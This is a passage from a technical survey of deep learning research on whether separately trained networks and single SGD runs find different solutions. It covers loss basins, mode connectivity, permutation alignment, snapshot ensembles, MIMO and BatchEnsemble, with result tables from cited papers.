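Networks with low loss can make different predictions. Fort and colleagues joined two separately trained medium networks by a curved low-loss path. Accuracy stayed about the same along the path, but the predictions changed substantially. A run that traveled far along such a path would pass through quite different functions, but checkpoints from a single run are similar, which suggests that SGD does not usually travel that far. Di Carlo and colleagues measured a rise in curvature along low-loss paths, which may be one reason.

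Attempts to make a single run search more widely have only partly closed the gap with separately trained networks. One method repeatedly raises the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, then lowers it so the network settles on another. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-18 this way for 150 epochs, in three cycles of 50. The cyclic runs did well in absolute terms, but on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, solutions from different cycles of the same run were less diverse than separately trained networks, and the difference was statistically significant.

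One run can contribute only so much to an ensemble. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), the accuracy of an ensemble of snapshots from one run levelled off as the number of snapshots grew. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the snapshots' predictions, and the formula for correlated errors also predicts such a plateau.

### Improvement within a small region

The function-space results are good evidence against the idea that SGD diffuses evenly over all good solutions, but they don't rule out that the slow phase improves the network. A network can go from 88% to 90% accuracy by changing its predictions on just 2% of the test images, whereas two unrelated networks with 90% accuracy would disagree on nearly 19%. The changes that improve a network can therefore be small compared with the differences between runs. In Ren and colleagues' VGG-11 branches, test loss fell with longer training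 at a high learning rate, which is compatible with the checkpoints making very similar predictions.

The results also do not show when separate runs diverge. Networks with different initial weights already differ at the start, and Fort and colleagues mostly compared them after training. They tested initial weights and data order separately and found that both affected the final predictions, with initial weights mattering more. Data order had a larger effect at higher learning rates. Even runs with the same initial weights and batches gave slightly different predictions on graphics processors, though they were identical on Google's TPU chips. To find out when the differences become permanent, researchers need to copy a network partway through training and train the copies separately, as Frankle and colleagues did.

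Language models show that runs can part in function space after first coming together. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average difference between the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. They found four periods:

1. All the models give nearly uniform predictions.
2. Their predictions become sharply more similar.
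3. Their predictions become sharply less similar.
4. Their predictions slowly become more similar again.

Larger models became similar again faster, and smaller ones never became similar again. Frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words.

The fourth period complicates the comparison between late checkpoints and separate runs. In large models, late training moved separate runs towards similar predictions, so a small difference between them would not mean that each run had searched widely. They could all be learning the same regularities of the language. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in their small byte-level transformers, the disagreement between seeds stayed nearly constant beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight. The small size of these models may explain why they differ from the large ones.

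### Do networks in one basin share more errors?

Fort and colleagues compared runs without measuring barriers, so their results do not directly link basins to predictions. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) tests this link using two copies of a network, trained from the same initial weights on separate halves of CIFAR-10 under conditions in which no barrier formed between them. The paper compares ensembles built from points on the line between the copies with ensembles of networks trained from different initial weights.

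The table gives the share of test images on which two members made the same mistake, and the accuracy of the averaged predictions.

| Network | Same mistake, one basin | Same mistake, different starts | Ensemble accuracy, one basin | Ensemble accuracy, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 19.7% | 10.5% | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11 | 19.6% | 11.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 24.5% | 18.5% | 52.4% | 53.8% |

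In the two convolutional networks, members from one basin made the same mistake almost twice as often as members from different basins, and their ensembles were five to six percentage points less accurate. The effect was weaker in the fully connected network, where members' weight vectors could be nearly at right angles even within one basin.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the members from one basin all lie on the line between just two trained networks and had little chance to differ, while each member with a different start had its own training run. A better test would compare equal numbers of separately trained networks inside and outside one basin. This experiment leaves open whether a carefully built ensemble could get enough variety from a single basin.

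### When separate runs learn the same function

Separate training runs do not always learn different functions. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, often learn nearly the same function in each run. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that different models produced nearly identical images when they started from the same random noise and generated images with a procedure that adds no further randomness. This held even when the models' architectures and training procedures differed. Two other kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, did not show this consistency.

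The models agreed in two situations. With little training data, large models memorized their training images, so they all reproduced the same ones. With much more data, they produced new images and still agreed with each other. Memorizing the same dataset cannot explain the second case, and *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) confirmed this by training models on two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no images in common. From the same noise, models trained on different sets produced images that were more similar to each other than to their nearest training images. A simple linear model, which can use only the mean and covariance of the images, reproduced much of the effect.

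The difference from classifiers probably comes from the training task. A diffusion model learns to predict the original image from a noisy one, and each noisy image has one best prediction, the average of all the originals that could have produced it. Training covers a wide range of noisy images, so it determines the function almost everywhere the model will be used. A classifier's training data specify the right answer only at the training images, so its function is much less constrained elsewhere.

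*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs. Their outputs were similar when they started from heavy noise but diverged when there was little noise to remove. The models thus shared the coarse structure of faces but not all of the fine detail.

Ensembling diffusion models helps very little. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of five separately trained models at every step of generating CIFAR-10 images. The training loss fell only from 0.0284 to 0.0280. The FID, an image quality measure where lower is better, rose from an average of 4.79 for single models to 4.98. With four models trained on larger face images, the FID fell from 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single model reached 21.7.

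The similarity of the models' predictions only partly explains why the ensemble did not improve image quality. Razafindralambo and colleagues made the models more varied by changing the scale of their initial weights, and the ensemble still did not help. They also found that small changes to the predictions could make FID vary erratically, so a better prediction of the noise need not give better images.

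Diffusion models show that the original comparison between late checkpoints and separate runs works only when the training data allow many different functions. If every run learns nearly the same function, late checkpoints will resemble separate runs however widely the slow phase searches. Separately trained classifiers can differ more, so the similarity of their checkpoints is evidence about the search.

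### The case for a single larger network

Abe and colleagues argue that even if separate runs find different functions, an ensemble usually doesn't capture anything that a single network couldn't learn. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

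The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve on the same images. Abe and colleagues calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image, and the gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the newer one. They expected about the same correlation between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matched performance. An ensemble's diversity therefore seems to indicate how much a larger network would improve, at least on these tasks.

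Abe and colleagues also tested whether diversity gives ensembles a special advantage on unfamiliar data. The members' predictions did differ more on such data, as Fort and colleagues had found. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the predictions differed almost as much on familiar data as on unfamiliar data. The extra diversity arose because the unfamiliar data contained more images on which the members were uncertain.

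Among single networks, accuracy on the ordinary test set closely predicts accuracy on changed data. Abe and colleagues checked this with 137 models on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, and found that ensembles followed the same trend. Mixing architectures in one ensemble gave no extra robustness.

They agree that ensembles improve on their members, and they recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. Training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult, whereas the members of an ensemble can train in parallel.

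One theoretical reason for the match comes from *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), which studies models with a fixed layer of random features and a trained output layer. If each model has more features than training examples, averaging infinitely many of them gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Fitting the output layer is a convex problem, so an ensemble's benefit does not always come from finding different basins.

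Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested methods for making members' predictions more diverse in nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. In ensembles of large networks, encouraging diversity often made performance worse, and discouraging it often did little harm. Using better individual members was a more reliable way to improve an ensemble, even if they were less diverse.

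#### Evidence in favor of ensembles

Two recent results limit how far this argument extends. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a linear classifier on a network's internal features to test how useful they were on data unlike the network's training data. The combined features of several separately trained networks did much better than those of one large network, even though the large network had more weights.

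Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensembles become more competitive as language models grow. They split the loss that better modeling could remove into the part an ensemble removes and the part that remains. Across several families of public models, the part an ensemble removes scaled as the number of weights to the power −0.12 to −0.20, so a model ten times as large has 24% to 37% less to gain from an ensemble. The remaining part shrank faster, by roughly 42% to 53% for the same tenfold increase, so an ensemble removes a growing share of the removable loss. They predict that, with the total number of weights and the amount of training data held fixed, several models will compete with one larger model at large scales.

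Separate runs can reach different functions even if one larger network could match their average. An ensemble's advantage over its members is therefore evidence that the runs differ, but it doesn't show how many better solutions a single run missed.

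## Could a single basin supply a whole ensemble?

A deep ensemble takes its members from different basins. It could outperform a single run because one basin contains too little variety, or because SGD fails to find the variety that is there. To distinguish between these explanations, Lion, Noci and colleagues built ensembles within a single basin in *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024).

### Two ensembles kept in one basin

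Most of their experiments used a ResNet-20 four times as wide as the standard one, and every ensemble had five members. They kept the members in one basin in two ways. In the first, they trained one network until its learning rate had fallen to 0.01, held the rate there, and saved five checkpoints at regular intervals. This greatly prolongs the slow phase of a single run. In the second, they trained a network a little past its commitment time, made five copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order. Both ensembles average their members' predictions, as a deep ensemble does.

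Longer training alone can improve a network, so Lion and colleagues gave every method the same nominal number of epochs. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble consisted of five networks trained for 190 epochs each, or 950 in total. The single run also lasted 950 epochs, with a checkpoint every 190. Each branched network had 40 shared epochs and 150 of its own. The shared epochs only have to be run once, so the branched networks need 790 epochs in total, and the comparison slightly favors the deep ensemble.

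To check that the members shared a basin, they mixed all five sets of weights in random proportions λ₁ to λ₅ that add up to 1:

score = accuracy of the mixed network − (λ₁ · accuracy of member 1 + … + λ₅ · accuracy of member 5)

A score near zero or above means the mixtures work at least about as well as the members. The score averages 50 random mixtures, so it could miss a narrow barrier, but the mixtures come from the whole region between the five networks, not just the lines joining pairs. The deep ensembles scored −71.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, −68.2 on CIFAR-100 and −53.8 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A typical mixture on CIFAR-10 was right on only about 21% of images. On the same datasets, the branched runs scored −0.1, +0.9 and +0.8, and the checkpoints scored +1.5, +3.3 and +2.8. The checkpoints' scores are positive for the same reason that stochastic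 weight averaging works.

The table gives test accuracies, averaged over three repetitions.

| Dataset | Single network | Checkpoints of one run | Branched runs | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.00% | 94.17% | 94.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 74.95% | 75.92% | 78.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36% | 58.36% | 59.83% | 62.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the checkpoints delivered 70% of the deep ensemble's gain over a single network, and the branched runs 82%. Neither came close to the deep ensemble on the harder datasets, which left plenty of room for improvement. The shares there were 32% and 53% on CIFAR-100 and 40% and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. Five separate slow phases from a common start thus produced more useful variety than one slow phase five times as long.

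Copies branched earlier in training gave more varied predictions but were less well connected. Lion and colleagues branched at epoch 10 of 110 on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100 and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet. These points are later than the commitment times that Frankle and colleagues measured for pairs of ResNet-20 copies. Keeping five networks connected at once may require a later split, which makes their predictions somewhat less varied.

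Other kinds of network show a similar gap. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies transformers trained on many example datasets to make predictions for a new table of data. Two methods that explore the weights around a trained network removed part of the avoidable error, but less than a deep ensemble did. In the language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, copies that continued training only small added sets of weights (LoRA adapters) differed two to four times less than copies from the same checkpoint that trained all their weights.

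### Teaching one basin what the others know

Lion and colleagues then asked whether better ensembles exist inside the basin, even if ordinary training doesn't reach them. They used distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher:

1. Train an ordinary deep ensemble.
2. Take the first member's weights from just after its commitment time.
3. Make copies of these weights, and give each copy a different member of the deep ensemble as its teacher.
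4. Train each copy on a mixture of two goals, with a weight of 0.8 on matching the teacher's class probabilities and 0.2 on predicting the correct label.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the label because they also show which classes the teacher treats as similar. For example, it might give a picture 70% "cat", 25% "dog" and 5% "fox". Lion and colleagues softened the probabilities by dividing the raw class scores by 3 before converting them to probabilities, so that the less likely classes counted for more.

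The taught ensembles reached 94.46% on CIFAR-10, 77.56% on CIFAR-100 and 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet. They matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and came within 0.6 points of it on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Their connectivity scores were −0.6, +0.4 and −1.4, so the students shared a basin, although nothing in their training pushed them towards each other. They were also about as robust as a deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

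Distillation can improve a student regardless of what its teacher has learned, so Lion and colleagues also applied it to ordinary deep ensembles as a control. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble accuracy | Gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | One basin, no teachers | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
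| CIFAR-100 | One basin, with teachers | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate basins, no teachers | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate basins, with teachers | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One basin, no teachers | 55.80% | 59.83% | 4.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One basin, with teachers | 58.69% | 62.61% | 3.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Separate basins, no teachers | 55.36% | 62.85% | 7.49 |
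| Tiny ImageNet | Separate basins, with teachers | 58.65% | 63.29% | 4.64 |

Teaching hardly improved the deep ensembles, and Lion and colleagues conclude that the students in one basin gained from knowledge of the other basins. However, teaching improved the members within one basin by about 2 to 3 points on average, while the gain from combining them did not grow. Most of the improvement therefore came from stronger members rather than greater variety.

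Teaching seems to have transferred some variety to the networks in a single basin. In separate basins, it cut the gain from ensembling by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet, as expected if better networks have fewer errors left to correct. In a single basin, the gain fell by less than 0.2 points, so something probably offset that loss. When both kinds of ensemble were taught, separate basins still did better by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet.

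The experiment shows that a basin can contain five networks that together nearly match a deep ensemble. Ordinary SGD, started from the same weights and trained for just as long, did not find them. On these datasets, then, single-basin ensembles fall short largely because of how SGD searches the basin. The method does not save compute, because it requires training a complete deep ensemble first.

This seems to conflict with Fort and colleagues' earlier finding of little variety around a single solution. Lion and colleagues point out that those samples came from near a finished network, while their own students started from the commitment time and had most of training to move apart.

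The result was weaker for vision transformers trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, a single transformer reached 35.57% accuracy, branched runs 39.50%, the taught ensemble 42.31% and a deep ensemble 44.05%. The branched runs achieved 46% of the deep ensemble's gain over a single transformer, and teaching raised this to 79%.

Networks in the same basin can also differ in important ways. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), language models shared most of their training and then branched onto different mixtures of text. They stayed in one basin, but at 355 million weights, the average of two models did better than both in only 5 of 20 pairs.

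### Are separate basins copies of one another?

Distillation is a laborious way to bring a network into another basin. If separate basins differed only in how the hidden units are numbered, renumbering the units would be a much simpler way.

A small network shows why the numbering of the hidden units matters. It has one input x and two hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1, so it computes |x|. Swapping the units gives incoming weights −1 and 1, and the network still computes |x|. Halfway between these settings, both incoming weights are 0 and the output is 0 for every input, so there is a barrier between two networks that compute the same function.

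Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer with m units has m! possible orders, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent arrangements of a ResNet-50 at about 10^55,109. Every basin therefore has a vast number of copies. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most SGD solutions lie in copies of a single basin, so that one can reorder their units until no barrier remains between any two. If so, one basin would contain an entire deep ensemble, with all its variety.

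There are too many possible orders to try them all, so Ainsworth and colleagues developed three matching methods. The fastest compares only the weights. It goes through the layers in random sequence and reorders each one's units to make the second network's weights as similar as possible to the first's, keeping the other layers fixed. It repeats this until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The result may not be the best possible order, because finding that is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers.

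For pairs of networks, the method often worked:

- On MNIST, the barrier between fully connected networks disappeared.
- On CIFAR-10, it disappeared between ResNet-20 networks, but only if they were very wide. At normal width a barrier remained.
- On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues could not find connected pairs early in training. The barrier after matching shrank gradually during training, so separate runs can be aligned only after some training. They also constructed a set of weights that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the solutions SGD tends to reach.

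Later work supports the importance of width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) matched pairs of ResNet-20 networks and still found large barriers at one and two times the standard width. At 16 times, moving a tenth of the way towards the matched partner raised accuracy by about 0.18 points, while moving towards a random point had no effect. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) suggests that width itself may matter more than the extra reorderings it allows.

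Another approach is to give the units fixed roles before training, for example by freezing some of their weights at random values that are the same in every run. If reordering of the units causes the barriers, separate runs should then connect without first matching their units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why this works in some networks and fails in others. Real data often vary in only a few directions, so a unit with some inputs missing can recover them from related ones. Two units with different frozen weights may therefore still be able to learn each other's function, and they can swap roles between runs unless doing so requires much larger weights.

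### Realigning a whole ensemble

Connecting networks in pairs is not enough to put a whole ensemble in one basin, because two networks that are each aligned to a third may not be aligned to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes pairwise connectivity from the stronger claim that a single reordering of each network's units connects it to all the others. It conjectures that the stronger claim holds for sufficiently wide networks.

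Lion and colleagues tested the stronger requirement on their deep ensembles. They first used weight matching to align four members to the fifth, then extended the method to align every member to all the others at once. Reordering neurons cannot change the ensemble's accuracy, so alignment can affect only the connectivity score.

| Dataset | Original deep ensemble | Aligned to one member | Aligned to all members |
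|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

Alignment helped a good deal on CIFAR-10 and very little on Tiny ImageNet, and none of the realigned ensembles came close to sharing a basin. This is evidence that current matching methods cannot bring an ordinary ensemble into one basin, but it is only weak evidence against the conjecture. The networks were four times the standard width, well short of the widths at which pairs connect without a barrier, and the search may have missed a better reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues note that there are so many possible reorderings that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

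The problem may come partly from the matching procedure. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticizes a method of Ainsworth and colleagues that aligns each network to the average of the others, because that average may lie outside any basin. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

#### Transformers

Reordering is not enough for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also used rotation. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Rotating this list as a vector, and rotating the weights that read and write it to match, leaves the output unchanged if the normalization depends only on the vector's length. They rewrote the usual normalization to meet this condition, then trained the reordering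 and rotation directly to lower the loss of networks about halfway along the line between the two networks.

| Barrier in test loss | No alignment | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

These were the first barrier-free lines between independently trained vision transformers, but they join pairs of small models on small datasets. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) re-initialized all the attention and feed-forward layers of a transformer, retrained them from different seeds, and aligned the results with their own matching method. They found barrier-free lines only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after extensive trials with different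 attention-head orders and seeds. When they retrained only the first attention layer, barrier-free lines joined the networks on every dataset. A failed search cannot prove that no alignment exists, but nobody has yet shown that separately trained large language models lie in copies of one basin.

### Leaving the basin on purpose

An older approach is based on the assumption that a run must leave its basin to find useful variety. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, split one training run into several learning-rate cycles, like those that Fort and colleagues later tested. In each cycle the rate falls almost to zero, and they save the network before the rate jumps back up. The whole ensemble takes as much training as one network.

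They trained DenseNets, another kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs in six cycles of 50. The table compares test errors.

| Method, same total training | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary schedule | 24.42% | 19.25% |
| Snapshots of an ordinary run | 24.63% | 19.30% |
| Snapshots of a cyclic run | 21.93% | 17.41% |
| New random start in every cycle | 22.51% | 18.38% |

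The cyclic run did better than short separate runs because each cycle built on what the network had already learned. With more training, the separate runs overtook it. On ImageNet the benefit was small. Two cycles lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33%, and three cycles lowered it only to 23.96%.

Huang and colleagues found error barriers between most of the cyclic snapshots and the final network, and attributed the snapshots' variety to these barriers. Their comparison with an ordinary run is not a clean test of that idea, because the ordinary run's early snapshots were inaccurate and only its last two came from the final basin. The checkpoints of Lion and colleagues were all late and accurate, and they improved on a single network without leaving the basin. They also had five times the training, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

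Crossing a barrier gives a run less diversity than starting again from a new initialization. Huang and colleagues found that a full snapshot ensemble was only about as good as two independently trained networks, which is consistent with the limited diversity between cycles in the later tests. Snapshot ensembling is still attractive when training takes a lot of compute, because it uses less than training each network separately. *q0* (2026) applies the method to pretraining by running a few trajectories in parallel, each with several learning-rate cycles, and saving a snapshot at the end of every cycle.

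## What do subnetworks trained inside one network show?

Snapshot ensembles collect several solutions one after another from a single run. A run can also train several solutions at the same time, as subnetworks, which are parts of a larger network that can each do the whole task. This helps to explain why a single run usually ends with so little variety. SGD may be unable to reach several different solutions in one run, or the ordinary training task may not push it toward them.

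### One network with several inputs

Havasi and colleagues developed the multi-input multi-output method, or MIMO, in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020). It changes only the first and last layers of a network:

1. Widen the input layer so that the network takes M examples at once, and give the network M outputs.
2. At each training step, draw the M examples independently and train each output to predict the label of its own example.
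3. At test time, feed the same example into all M inputs and average the M predictions.

The extra connections add about 0.03% to the 36.5 million weights of a ResNet-28-10, a wide image classifier.

Each output learns to ignore the other inputs because they carry no information about its label. A small linear model shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The label of the first example is x₁ itself, and the first output is ax₁ + bx₂. If the two examples are independent, the average squared error is

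(a − 1)² + b²

The error is lowest only at a = 1 and b = 0, so training pushes b to zero. If both inputs always hold the same example, the error is (a + b − 1)², which is zero whenever a + b = 1. Then b need not go to zero, and the output can still depend on the second input.

In a deep network, all M outputs use the same last hidden layer. A hidden unit that responds to two examples gives each output a signal mixed with irrelevant information about the other example. Training can avoid this by reserving each unit for one example, which divides the network into subnetworks.

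### Evidence that the subnetworks are separate

Havasi and colleagues tested this division in a ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. They varied one input while holding the others fixed, and measured how much each of the 8,190 hidden activations changed. Whether the network took two inputs or three, almost every activation responded to one input and hardly at all to the others.

They also repeated Fort and colleagues' loss landscape study on a small convolutional network with three subnetworks (M = 3). The subnetworks share the body of the network, so the straight lines between them change only the weights of the input and output layers. The three subnetworks lay in separate regions of high accuracy, with barriers between them. A t-SNE map of their test predictions during training showed three paths that ended in different places. In the larger ResNet-28-10, the subnetworks disagreed with each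 other about as often as separately trained networks did.

As a control, Havasi and colleagues trained networks with several outputs but only one shared input. In the small network, all the outputs ended in the same basin and made essentially the same predictions. Extra outputs therefore produce several solutions only if they also receive different examples during training.

The landscape plots are the weakest part of this evidence. They come from a network with only three convolutional layers, and they vary only the weights in the input and output layers, whereas the usual barrier test changes all the weights. Because the subnetworks use different hidden units, an input layer halfway between two of them feeds each at roughly half strength, so a drop in accuracy there is unsurprising. The disagreement figures also need some care, because the subnetworks were slightly less accurate than a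 full network, and lower accuracy by itself tends to raise disagreement. The activation measurements and the shared-input control are more convincing.

Together, these results suggest that the lack of variety in an ordinary run comes partly from how the task is posed. A single run of SGD can reach several different solutions if the task rewards keeping them separate. But MIMO does not show that the weights search widely during the slow phase, because the full set of weights still follows one path to one endpoint, which contains all the solutions as subnetworks.

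### Accuracy and calibration

The table compares ResNet-28-10 networks. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. MIMO and the shared-input network had three outputs, and the deep ensemble had four members.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
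| Single network | 96.0% | 2.3% | 79.8% | 8.6% |
| Several outputs, one shared input | 95.9% | 2.2% | 79.5% | 4.8% |
| MIMO | 96.4% | 1.0% | 82.0% | 2.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 1.0% | 82.7% | 2.1% |

MIMO achieved about three quarters of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-100 and two thirds on CIFAR-10, and its calibration was about as good as the ensemble's. A prediction took 0.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.63 for the single network and 2.54 for the ensemble.

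MIMO took much more computation to train than the single network. It trained for 250 epochs instead of 200, with every image repeated four times in its batch. Havasi and colleagues put the total close to that of training a full ensemble.

#### How many subnetworks fit?

As M grew, each subnetwork became slowly less accurate. The accuracy of the averaged prediction peaked between M = 2 and M = 4.

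Havasi and colleagues had expected room for three or four subnetworks, because researchers can often remove 70% to 80% of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy. Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, explain why fewer fit. If M subnetworks divide the hidden units evenly, each has 1/M of them. A weight connects two units and is useful only if both belong to the same subnetwork, so each subnetwork has about 1/M² of the weights. That is about 11% each with M = 3, which leaves two thirds of all the weights unused, and about 6% each with M = 4.

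Smaller networks may not have enough capacity for several independent subnetworks. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reports that even three subnetworks can significantly reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets. A ResNet-50 could not fit two independent subnetworks on ImageNet, so Havasi and colleagues gave both subnetworks the same image with probability ρ during training. With ρ = 0.6, accuracy rose to 77.5%, the same as an ensemble of four networks and higher than the 76.1% of a single network.

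The linear model also shows what this repetition does. Its error becomes

(a − 1)² + b² + 2ρ(a − 1)b

The best weights are still a = 1 and b = 0, but moving away from them along the line a + b = 1 now raises the error only 1 − ρ times as much, or 40% as much at ρ = 0.6. The subnetworks can share more features, but their predictions then become more similar.

When subnetworks share all their features, the variety between them disappears. Sun and colleagues tested this on MixMo, a version of MIMO that mixes two images inside the network by pasting a patch of one into the other. In an ordinary MixMo network, almost every feature served only one subnetwork. They then hid from each output the regions that belonged to the other image, so that both outputs could use every feature, and gave the two input layers the same starting weights. On CIFAR-100, with a small WideResNet-28-2, these changes raised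 the average accuracy of the subnetworks from 71.6% to 79.0%. The ensemble also scored 79.0%, because the subnetworks had become identical.

On a wider network, Sun and colleagues got slightly better results from a compromise that allowed full sharing at the start and gradually withdrew it over the first 100 epochs. The subnetworks averaged 81.6% and their ensemble reached 82.4%, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary MixMo ensemble.

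#### Later tests of MIMO

Recent results are less favorable. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a vision transformer trained first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one reached 80.67% accuracy. The MIMO version reached 80.59%, and an ensemble of three networks reached 82.19%. However, MIMO was slightly better than the single network at ranking its predictions by how likely they were to be right.

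Lafage and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using four members for each ensemble method. On the overlap between predicted and true regions, MIMO scored 70.95%, slightly below the single network's 71.55%, while the deep ensemble scored 74.93%. MIMO's advantage seems to depend on the network having plenty of spare capacity.

Researchers still use the idea outside image classification. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on MIMO for agents that learn from recorded experience. It notes that fitting more than two subnetworks is difficult, and instead explicitly defines which parts of the model are shared and which belong to each member.

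### BatchEnsemble and other ways to share weights

MIMO subnetworks share nearly all of the network's weight matrices but end up using different parts of them. Other methods that put an ensemble into one network do not always produce different solutions.

BatchEnsemble gives member i the weight matrix

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

Here W is a matrix shared by all members, rᵢ and sᵢ are short lists of numbers that belong to member i, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each member thus rescales the rows and columns of the same matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 8,000 weights on top of the shared million, while four separate networks would need four million.

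Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble's members hardly differ. After 75 epochs of training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble reached 93.8% accuracy, a single network 94.1% and a deep ensemble 95.2%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between members' predictions was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. On unfamiliar images from SVHN, it was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, four BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1.

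Zamyatin and colleagues point out that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations open to separate networks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MIMO also shares nearly all its weights and still finds different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the members' own adjustments are small compared with the shared weights, and their shared gradient overwhelms these adjustments. Interference between examples probably also matters. A MIMO network processes several examples in the same hidden units at once, so a unit that serves two subnetworks hurts both. BatchEnsemble members process their examples separately, so they can all use the same features without interfering with each other.

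The finding may not hold for every network. The 2020 paper that introduced BatchEnsemble reported better results with wider networks that trained for 250 to 375 epochs. Havasi and colleagues also found some variety among BatchEnsemble members in a ResNet-28-10, though less than in MIMO.

Results on other kinds of data are mixed too. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026), BatchEnsemble largely matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. On the California regression dataset, both had an error of about 0.18 on test data that differed from the training data, compared with about 0.54 for a single network. But BatchEnsemble's members varied less, even though its error was similar. The part of the predicted variance that came from differences between members was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

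#### Separate later layers

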